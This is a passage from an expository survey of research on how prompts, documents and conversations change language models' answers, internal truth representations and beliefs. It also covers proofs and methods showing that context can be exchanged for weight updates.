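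In real contracts, definitions helped less. One contract uses "Trademarks" only for names listed in an exhibit. Without that definition, GPT-5.6-terra said that a distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that wasn't on the list. On 1,500 contract questions, adding the definitions corrected 163 of the model's 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. The remaining errors can't all be attributed to old meanings, because some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and models wrote the questions and answers. One of the researchers checked nine of the questions, most of them chosen because other models disagreed about the answer, and found that six were faulty or lacked support in the source.

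A prompt can also give a word a meaning without giving it all the properties of a familiar word. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.4, and found that they could work out from context what an invented word meant, and even whether someone was using it for a container or for its contents. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child", and the models followed this pattern for familiar adjectives but not for invented ones. The researchers point out that people may recognise an invented adjective as the same type of word as "asleep", while the models may not. If so, the models could apply the pattern but lacked information about the word's type.

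In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), models saw a picture of an object with an invented name and later had to name similar objects. They used the invented name most for unfamiliar objects and least for familiar ones, which already had names. Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted it more often than the other models, while GPT-4o Mini strongly preferred the usual names. GPT-4o Mini may still have learned what "dax" meant, just as someone who knows that "feline" means a cat may still say "cat".

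The opposite problem arises when the prompt demands that a model use the word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B and two Gemini 2.5 models the word "~foo" with ten examples, and measured how well their later replies fitted the concept. The prompt also told the models to adhere strictly to the definition implied by the examples. Their replies could therefore fit better because they were following an instruction to write in a certain way, or because "~foo" had gained a new meaning for them. Asking a model to judge whether other people had used the word correctly would require it to know the meaning but not to write in that style.

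There is little evidence about how model size affects performance on invented words. Llama 3 8B struggled and GPT-5.4 succeeded, but on different tests. GPT-6-astra made fewer errors than DeepSeek V4 Flash on new words, but it also made fewer on words with their usual meanings.

### Documents that contradict training

Software usually adds a document to a prompt to inform the model about the world, not to redefine words. If the document says that the capital of France is London, "capital" and "London" keep their ordinary meanings and the statement is false. A model that then answers "London" may have changed its belief, or it may be reporting what the document contains. It is much less likely to have reinterpreted the words than in the case of "π".

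To create a conflict, researchers first need a fact that the model knows. If the model has no prior belief, following a passage can't show that the passage changed it. *FIDES* (2026) edited passages so that they clearly supported a different answer, and dropped any question that the model couldn't answer correctly without a passage. The most common reason for rejecting a case was that the model didn't know the original answer well enough. The standard method scored between 61 and 69 on faithfulness to the edited passages, but this was with LLaMA2-13B, a model from 2023.

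Other studies give very different figures. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile them, and reports these results among others:

| Study | Type of conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues (2021) | one passage with a name replaced | models kept the remembered answer in 47% of cases |
| Xie and colleagues (2024) | fluent passage written to support the false answer | models followed the passage in 96% of cases |
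| Chen and colleagues (2022) | 50 to 100 passages | models gave the remembered answer in under 3.6% of cases |

*Three Regimes* attributes the differences to the quality and amount of the evidence. We would expect this if passages changed beliefs, since people also find a coherent account more convincing than one with a word swapped, but a model that merely copied an answer might also copy it more often after reading it fifty times. The studies also used different models, so they can't show whether size makes a model more or less likely to follow a document.

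A better way to detect compliance is to vary the instruction alone. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) uses pairs of prompts with the same passage and question, where one tells the model to follow the passage and the other tells it to rely on what it already knows. Suppose the passage says that London is the capital of France. If the answer switches from "London" to "Paris" with the instruction, the passage hasn't removed or replaced the model's knowledge of the French capital. Because only the instruction differs, the pairs can also be used to look for the "knob", which is whatever inside the model controls the switch.

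Asking the model what it believes may not work as well. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes complying with a document from noticing a conflict and resolving it. Its method asks for the model's own answer after the model has read the document, which the researchers acknowledge isn't the same as the answer it would have given without the document. Asking in a fresh conversation avoids this problem, but because the weights are the same, it only shows what the model believed before reading the document and can't show whether reading it changed that belief.

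*Three Regimes* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7 per cent when the prompt also contained a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. Obedience doesn't easily explain the drop, because a model that was simply doing what the task required should have ignored the passage. The model may have come to accept what the passage said, or the passage may have drawn it towards an answer that it would have rejected if asked directly. We could test this with questions whose answers depend on the false claim without repeating it. For example, if the passage said that London was the capital of France, we could ask which river a visitor to the French parliament might cross. A model that had accepted the claim should answer the Thames, while one that had only copied the name would still answer the Seine.

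There is also some evidence that models don't weigh documents against memory as a careful reader would. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote published in 2026, describes experiments on whether a passage could persuade a model to change its answer. It reports that passages were less persuasive about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted persuasion better than how well known it was. A careful reader would trust a passage more when the fact changes over time, because a remembered answer about who holds an office is more likely to be out of date than one about where a river runs.

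## How a conversation changes what internal representations stand for

We often can't tell from a model's answers whether it accepts a false claim or is only repeating it. The vectors inside the network may help. If they differ between true and false answers along some direction, we can check whether the vector at a false answer moves towards the true side once the model starts giving that answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that this shift can happen within a few exchanges.

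### Fitting a "factuality" direction

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions about basic facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed just by telling the two words apart.

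They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the vector at the answer. This let them examine answers that Gemma would not have given itself. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, to nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The regression gives the vector *h* at an answer the score

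φ = u · h + b,

where *u* is a list of numbers as long as *h* and *b* is a constant. A high score means that the regression classes the answer as factual, and *u* is the "factuality" direction.

The *margin* summarises how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones:

margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)],

with the sum taken over all the questions in a set. Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound. The question then adds 5 to the margin, and if the two scores swapped, it would subtract 5. The constant *b* cancels out, so the margin stays the same if a conversation lowers every score by the same amount.

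To test a direction fitted to questions with no earlier text, the researchers put a short exchange before each question. In it, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the assistant gives absurd answers, such as that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. The direction failed the test, and its margin on ordinary science questions became negative. It might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one but not on opposite day.

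Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the fitting data, still labelled by which answer was true. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would do badly on this mixture. They used the direction fitted to the mixture in their main experiments.

### Chakras and consciousness

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends up calling itself a god.

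The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions about the conversation's own topic it became negative, so wrong answers now scored as more factual than right ones. Gemma's own answers changed too:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
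| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result. A merely confused model would get about half of the questions right by chance, so a score of zero means the model consistently gave wrong answers. The consciousness score of 36.4 per cent is closer to guessing, and people disagree about the right answers to some of those questions. The identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", were meant to be general, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3 per cent after the conversation in which the model calls itself a god.

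Gemma had not written the assistant's replies in either conversation. When the researchers asked Gemma nearly the same questions about consciousness and let it write its own replies, the scores flipped in much the same way.

False claims in the text are not enough to cause a flip. Lampinen and colleagues also tried conversations in which the user asks for a story and the model supplies one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the scores for questions about its subject. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious had more effect, but still much less than the other conversations.

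In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking. An added exchange at the end of a conversation could also partly reverse the change. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially but did not become positive. The margin for general questions unexpectedly shrank, although accuracy on them remained at 94.8 per cent.

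The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. That may be because small models make less use of long conversations. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it scored only 52.2 per cent on the consciousness questions with no earlier text, which left no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

Lampinen and colleagues list several limits. They tested few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. They took the vectors after the answer, so the experiment can't show that those vectors caused the answer. Asking the question may affect the vectors, and the mechanism is unknown. They also picked the layer partly for how well it classified general questions after the conversations, which would favour finding that general facts were stable. But the pattern was similar in other layers where they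 could detect factuality, and the 95 per cent accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

### Familiar words on a new grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) studied how context changes the relations between vectors. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long list of words by moving repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour, and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt did not mention the grid.

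For each word, the researchers averaged the vectors from its recent occurrences. They plotted these averages along the first two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. With enough text, the plot looked like the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, as they were on the ring.

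Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which is small when neighbouring words have similar vectors. Apart from a constant factor, it is

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

summed over all pairs of neighbours *i* and *j*. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" stand in a row, and each vector is a single number. If the numbers are 1, 6 and 2, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If they change to 1, 2 and 3, it falls to 1 + 1 = 2. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

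When words already have an order from training, a prompt can add a new order without removing the old one. The vectors for the days of the week form a ring in calendar order, which the model learned in training. Park and colleagues used prompts that placed the days on a new ring in a shuffled order. The calendar ring remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough text in the prompt, the model still predicted the next day well according to the new ring.

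It is less clear whether the model uses the new arrangement to predict the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. If "car" followed "apple" earlier in the list, a model can predict "car" the next time it reaches "apple". This rule always gives a valid step because consecutive words are neighbours. In the paper's experiments, disabling the attention heads that carry out the rule substantially reduced performance.

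Park and colleagues considered copying and found that accuracy did not rise as it would if a model needed to see each word only once or twice. The model could still be copying in a less reliable way that needs more repetitions. Other experiments are designed to distinguish the explanations better. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each place on a hidden grid has several words, and the text shows one of them at random. Two words can therefore belong to neighbouring places without ever having appeared together, and the model can't predict a step between them by copying. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) makes a grid and a ring compete in the same text. The grid has 24 connections and the ring 16, so a model that infers the whole structure might need extra text to settle on the grid, whereas a model that copies should not.

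A model may make little use of even a correct arrangement of its vectors. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found similar grids and lines in the vectors of three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models predicted valid next words when the list began their own reply. They did much worse when the same list was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a reply, although the vectors were arranged at least as well.

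The researchers also gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and asked them to apply it to a new word. The best scores were about 40 per cent, on the smaller grid. Some models scored above 75 per cent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule if they were told where the words were. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, did better with words in a line but failed on grids. Newer models may do better.

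Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if it is present but plays no part in the model's response. If the rest of the network can't use the new position of "apple", there is little reason to say that "apple" now stands for a place on the grid. A flipped factuality score could also be inert.

### How much text a change takes

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats a prompt as evidence about which of two personas the model should have. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered whether it would make various statements. The prompt already contained up to 128 answers that suited a particular persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers also *steered* the model by adding to its vectors a multiple *m* of a direction associated with the persona.

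By Bayes' rule, the odds on a persona after some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the persona explains the evidence than the alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α).

Here *N* is the number of examples, and *b* represents how likely the persona was before any examples or steering. The constants *a* and γ set the strength of steering and of the examples, and α makes each further example count for less. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the log odds reach zero at 16 examples, since 1.5 × √16 = 6. If steering adds 3, they reach zero at four examples.

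The researchers fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five personas, and the correlation for the number of examples needed was 0.97. The formula describes average behaviour and covers only two alternatives, such as having a persona or not.

The evidence here is about which persona should answer, not about whether life has a meaning, so a model could follow the formula exactly without changing its view of life, if it has one. The prompt supplies *N*, but the fitted constants describe how a particular network responds to it, so a network with different weights could need many more or far fewer examples.

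Opinions can also change without a list of examples. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models questions, gave them another task, and then asked the same questions again. In one task, two models debated for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a risky request. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure before answering survey questions about politics. The researchers also tested whether the model would act differently, for example by choosing a different tool for a job. The table gives the percentage of cases that changed:

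| Model | Stated view after debate | Action after debate | Stated view after reading | Action after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Some of these changes could be due to chance, since an undecided model may answer differently the second time anyway. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its stated political views after a web research task, so chance probably explains little of the 13.5 per cent it changed after reading.

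Reading could change a model's views even without the passages most relevant to the survey topic. In some conservative texts, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic. Grok 4's view still changed in 90 per cent of cases, the same rate as with the full texts, although DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent. If Grok's changes had depended on the arguments about each topic, removing the most relevant sentences should have affected that rate. Grok's result better fits the explanation that the text as a whole suggests what sort of person is answering.

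Geng and colleagues measured what models said and did, and left the study of their internal vectors for later work. If a model's words and actions both change, its beliefs could have changed, or it could be consistently playing a different role.

### Moving away from the default assistant

*The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model is from its usual role. The researchers prompted three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions designed to bring out differences between the roles. For each model, they averaged the vectors from each role's answers and, separately, those from its answers as the ordinary assistant. The axis is the direction from the mean of the role averages to the assistant average.

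Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 rounds. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though nobody had asked them to play a role. So a conversation about consciousness, like the one given to Gemma, is the kind that tends to move a model away from its default.

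The position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A statistical model given only that message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply moved from the one before. The dependence on the latest message fits the quick reversals in the staged debate. But the axis measures resemblance to the assistant, not truth, so a model playing a ghost can still get facts about chakras right.

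### Three readings of a flipped direction

There are at least three ways to describe what the factuality direction represents before and after the chakra conversation.

On the *variable content* reading, the direction behaves like the word "I". The weights fix a constant rule that gives the direction different contents in different contexts. A high score might mean "true" when there is no earlier text and "accepted in this conversation" later on.

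On the *wrong label* reading, the direction always had a single content, such as "fits what has been said", and researchers mistook it for truth because the two coincide in ordinary text.

On the *role* reading, the direction marks what is true according to the model's role. "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories, and a reader who keeps track of that is not mistaken about London. Likewise, if a network gave the chakra claims a high score, the score would be accurate for the role and need not be an error about chakras.

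| Finding | Variable content | Wrong label | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts keep their scores | only if the rule takes account of the question's topic | expected, if the text doesn't bear on them | expected, if the role includes knowing them |
| Stories have little effect | depends on the rule | unexpected, if any earlier text counts | expected, since the model is only the storyteller |
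| Scores follow the speaker in a debate | depends on the rule | expected, if only the current speaker's claims count | expected |

"Depends on the rule" is a weakness of the variable content reading, because F_w allows almost any pattern. The question is part of the input text, so it can affect the content. To make a prediction, we have to state the rule in advance, as we can for "I". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests one reason why topic could matter. In its experiments, some truth directions worked across many subjects and others worked in only one, and the general ones may be combinations of the specific ones. If so, a conversation could reverse the part for chakras and leave the part for physics unchanged.

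Steering gives some support to the variable content reading. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the vectors just before the answer, and adding it made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made "yes" less likely, so the rest of the network was responding differently to the same change. But the effect did not reverse with consciousness, and this was not the direction whose scores had flipped.

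Training could plausibly produce a direction that fits the wrong label reading. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network learned to separate true from false because this helped it predict what came next. A direction learned for prediction might track which claims belong together in a text, and track truth only as a consequence.

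The simplest versions of this reading don't fit the results well, though. If the direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, fitting it to the opposite-day questions should have failed. If it tracked agreement with any earlier text, the story about the sun should have had more effect. The remaining version is that the direction tracks something like "fits what this speaker has been saying", which is close to the role reading. We could distinguish the two by giving the model a character who believes in chakras and having that character lie about them. The lie would fit the character's recent statements but not the character's beliefs.

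Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model is playing a role than that its knowledge or beliefs change, mainly because of the debate and because replayed conversations work as well as Gemma's own. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found evidence that makes this harder to accept in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and collected false statements that the figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". For comparison, they used false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

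Prompting made Llama take on each identity in every test. The claim that the aether exists still scored as false, though it should have scored as true if the direction marked truth according to the role. The prompts lowered the scores of the figure's own false beliefs less than those of the comparison statements, but both stayed close together on the false side.

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from where the researchers took the vectors. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used the model's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues found much the same when they moved the statement to the model's side. How the role began is a more promising explanation. "You are Charles Darwin" is an open request to pretend, much like a request for a story, and stories also had little effect on Gemma. Nothing in the chakra conversation states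 that the model is pretending. If this difference explains the disagreement, the direction marks truth according to a role only when the text doesn't present the role as make-believe. The staged debate may be an exception, and the two studies also used different models and probes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

The network may still represent the original verdict after a flip along one direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) fits truth directions and measures their angles and lengths, so directions can be compared across contexts. If a direction fitted after the chakra conversation still separated true chakra answers from false ones, the network would represent both verdicts, as Llama represented the calendar order of the days alongside the new one.

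### General facts and the weights

The chakra conversation doesn't specify which other questions it should affect. Gemma has to treat questions about chakras, and some about its own identity, differently from a question about sound in space. It learned to distinguish these topics during training, so the selective flip depends on the weights as well as the conversation.

Gemma's answers to general questions stayed stable in the two conversations because the conversations were about something else. A prompt can still change these answers. On opposite day, Gemma got only 11.8 per cent of them right. Even then, the direction fitted to both kinds of prompt could still separate true answers from false ones. The prompt had reversed Gemma's answers without removing the distinction between true and false from its vectors, which fits compliance better than a change in meaning or belief.

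Sturgeon and colleagues also changed the weights. They scored statements on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training Llama on 300 answers in a historical figure's voice raised the score of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. Training it on bad medical advice, which makes a model behave badly in many other areas too, raised the score of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. When a user challenged them, the first model defended its false claims 14 per cent of the time and the second 56 per cent. So changing the weights doesn't guarantee a deep change either, and the effect depends on the kind of training.

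The comparison between Gemma sizes comes closest to changing the weights while keeping the text the same. The same conversation about chakras reversed the scores in the 27-billion-parameter model but hardly changed them in the 4-billion-parameter one, so the conversation alone did not determine what happened to the direction.

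## Exchanging context for weights

Comparing two sizes of Gemma on the same conversation only makes sense if we can separate the weights from the text. But engineers can delete a prompt and adjust the weights so that the model answers almost as if the prompt were still there. Mathematicians have proved that some networks can compute nearly any function with their weights unchanged, given the right prompt. If weights and prompts can substitute for each other, it may seem arbitrary to call the weights the rule and the prompt the context.

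### A prompt as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of the first exchange for one transformer layer, which consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward block. The paper examines what happens at a single token x, called the query, when we remove a chunk Y of the earlier text, such as a page of instructions.

Let W be the matrix by which the feed-forward block first multiplies its input. Let a be the output of attention at x when Y is absent, and let δA be the difference Y makes, so that attention gives a + δA when Y is present. (This a is a vector and has nothing to do with the acquisition context in F_w.) The theorem states that the layer gives the same output without Y if we add this matrix to W:

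ΔW = (W δA) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. The proof takes four steps:

1. With Y in the text, the block computes W(a + δA), which equals Wa + W δA.
2. Without Y, it computes only Wa. To make up the difference, we need a matrix M for which (W + M)a = Wa + W δA. Taking Wa from both sides leaves Ma = W δA.
3. Try M = (W δA) aᵀ / ‖a‖². Multiplying it by a gives (W δA)(aᵀa) / ‖a‖². Since aᵀa is the same number as ‖a‖², this equals W δA, as required.
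4. The rest of the block now receives exactly what it would have received with Y in the text, so it gives the same output.

The formula works unless a is zero. Other matrices would work too, but M changes W the least, measured by the sum of M's squared entries. Any other solution is M + N for some matrix N with Na = 0. The rows of N are perpendicular to a, while the rows of M are multiples of a, so adding N increases the sum.

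For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and δA = (0, 2). With Y in the text, the block computes (1, 2). The patch is the column (0, 2) times the row (1, 0), divided by 1, which is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Adding it to W gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and multiplying that matrix by a gives (1, 2) again.

Real layers also add the output of attention directly to the output of the feed-forward block. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding δA to another set of weights, the block's biases.

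### A second query

Now keep the same patch and try a second query, for which a = (0, 1). Multiplying the patch by this vector gives (0, 0), so the patch has no effect. But Y may well affect the second query. Suppose it adds (3, 0):

| Query | Attention without Y | Y adds | Result with Y | Result without Y, using the first patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
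| Second | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |

The second query has its own patch, with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). The two queries' vectors are perpendicular, so the sum of the two patches works for both. For a third query with a = (1, 1), the combined patch adds (3, 2), so it works only if Y also adds exactly (3, 2). One fixed patch can replace Y for every query only if W δA is linear in a, and since attention uses a softmax, we have no reason to expect that.

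Dherin and colleagues say that a single, fixed change to the weights can't exactly represent a context in transformers generally, but they found that one can come close. They calculated the exact change for each of up to 100 queries, then chose the single matrix that best fitted those changes. On simple regression problems, the matrix's error on new queries fell as they used more queries to choose it.

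Each token needs a new patch, which weakens the claim that the line between rule and context is arbitrary. Amira can replace "I am in Paris" with "Amira is in Paris" and say the same thing. But Ben can't use "Amira is in Paris" to say that he is in Paris, so the replacement doesn't show that "I" and "Amira" have the same meaning. Similarly, a patch can replace the page of instructions only at one token. The original weights stay the same for every token, which is what made them a counterpart to Kaplan's character.

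The patch also depends on the original weights, because W appears in the formula and the attention weights determine both a and δA. A network with other weights would turn the same page into a different patch, so the patch represents the page as this network processes it.

### Whole models

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to every position in the text and every layer, with a separate update for each position. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the designs of Llama, Gemma, Falcon and other current models. Some of these designs have no biases to absorb the second correction, so the method changes other weights instead.

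They tested the method on Gemma 3 with prompts such as a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model read the prompt, while the patched model received no earlier text. With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, they agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100 per cent.

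In practice, the patched model still depends on the prompt. For each new token, the algorithm runs the original model on the prompt and the reply so far, and records the output of every layer. It then calculates weight changes that would reproduce those outputs. Goldwaser and colleagues note that the method doesn't immediately give one update that absorbs the context for every query. They also point out that infinitely many updates would give the same output, so a prompt doesn't correspond to a unique weight change.

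The computer runs the original weights on the text without changing them, although one could still argue that the model trains itself as it reads. Dherin and colleagues show that we can write the successive patches as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training networks. On regression problems, the patches also reduced errors in much the same way as real training on the same examples. But they acknowledge that we could write any series of additions to the weights this way by choosing a suitable measure of error, and the computer never carries out these steps.

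### Training a prompt into the weights

A more practical way to replace a prompt is *context distillation*, which Askell and colleagues used in 2021. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe how it works. A "teacher" model reads a document c and a question x. A "student", which starts with the same weights, reads only the question. Training then changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities for each possible answer y closer to the teacher's, by reducing the quantity

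KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher has read a hospital's drug policy and gives "4 mg" a probability of 0.9 and "2 mg" a probability of 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The quantity is then about 0.37. It falls to zero when the two models agree.

A student trained on a single question may learn only the answer to it, so the usual method trains on many questions about the document. Unlike a patch from the theorem, the resulting weights are meant to work for questions the student hasn't seen.

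Distilling each document separately is slow, so Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network, called a *hypernetwork*, to do it in one step. In less than a second, the hypernetwork turns a document into an *adapter*, a small set of numbers to add to the language model's weights. The language model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

They first tested this by hiding a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The language model, Gemma 2 2B, can read about 8,000 tokens at once. With the adapter, it retrieved the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens.

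Ordinary reading comprehension was harder. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with the adapter reached 82.5 per cent of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. This was better than ordinary context distillation with limited computing time, and roughly equal to the model's score when the passage stayed in the prompt but was shortened to 40 per cent of its length.

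Other systems use similar methods. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) also trains its generator to match a teacher that has read the document. *SHINE* (2026) tests whether a model can reproduce a Wikipedia article from the adapter alone, and reports consistently low error. This is good evidence that the adapter stores the article, though a model could recite an article without being able to use the information in it.

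Different methods can also encode the same document very differently in the weights. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, compared adapters from hypernetworks with adapters from ordinary training. The hypernetworks' adapters resembled one another across documents, while those from ordinary training had almost nothing in common. So we can't expect a document to produce the same pattern of numbers under every method.

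These systems do show that much of what a prompt contributes can move into the weights. For example, if Birch hospital trained the model on its lorazepam page, the facts about who wrote the page would move from the setting to the acquisition context. When the limit changed, somebody would have to replace the adapter instead of editing the page.

So engineers can choose whether to put a page of text in the context or train its contents into the weights, but the two are still distinct. Similarly, writers have to explain a word such as "podcast" when it is new, and later it appears in dictionaries. Its meaning has moved from the surrounding text into the language, but at any given time there is a difference between a word that readers already know and one that the writer has to explain.

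### One network and many functions

The exchange in the other direction keeps the weights fixed and relies on the prompt instead. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, given a suitable prefix. The prefix is a series of vectors that goes directly into the attention calculation, and the vectors need not correspond to words.

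Despite the word "pretrained" in the title, the proof relies on particular weights and doesn't cover whatever weights training produces. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that training may never reach or even approach the weights that this result and several like it require. For example, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a special "meta-transformer", and *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses an eight-layer network with an unusual function in its first layer.

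Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, designed one transformer and proved that, with the right prompt of actual tokens, it can compute any computable function, meaning any function that some computer program could work out given enough time and memory. The prompt contains a program written with a few simple instructions, such as "write 0", "move left" and "if this bit is 1, go to step 3". The transformer carries out the program by generating a record of each step, followed by the answer. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention.

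Hsu and Lai avoid special weights altogether by using a one-layer network with random weights and no training. Their prompt consists of vectors that encode known values of the function. If the function has values y₁, y₂ and so on at the points x₁, x₂ and so on, the network's output at a new point x is close to

Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²).

This is an average of the known values that counts nearby points more, and h sets how quickly a point's influence decreases with distance. If the value is 10 at 0 and 20 at 1, the estimate at 0.5 is 15. For a smooth function on the surface of a sphere, making the prompt four times as long roughly halves the average squared error.

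This comes closest to a case in which the weights contribute nothing in particular, since the prompt contains all the information about the function. But Hsu and Lai have to calculate each prompt from the network's actual weights. As a simplified example, if a network multiplies the number in its prompt by 2 and we need it to output 6, the right prompt is 3. In a network that multiplies by −1, the same prompt gives −3.

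In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested a trained Llama 4 model on a system of 1,857 rules that can imitate any computer. Each rule takes a pair of symbols and returns one or two new ones. Software gives the model the first two symbols of a long string, adds the model's answer to the end of the string, moves along by one symbol and repeats. With a system prompt that the researchers found by automated search, the model applied every rule correctly. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) had reported a similar result for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules.

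Lewandowski and colleagues got the same 1,857 rules out of small networks with random weights, without using a system prompt. They trained two further networks to translate the symbols into inputs for the random network and to translate its outputs back.

| Result | Weights | What controls the network | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | particular weights | chosen vectors | continuous functions, approximately |
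| Qiu and colleagues | designed by hand | a program written in tokens | all computable functions |
| Hsu and Lai | random | vectors calculated from the weights | a large class of continuous functions, approximately |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | trained (Llama 4) | a system prompt and a string of symbols | all computable functions |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | random | a trained code for the symbols | all computable functions |

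### Limits on prompting

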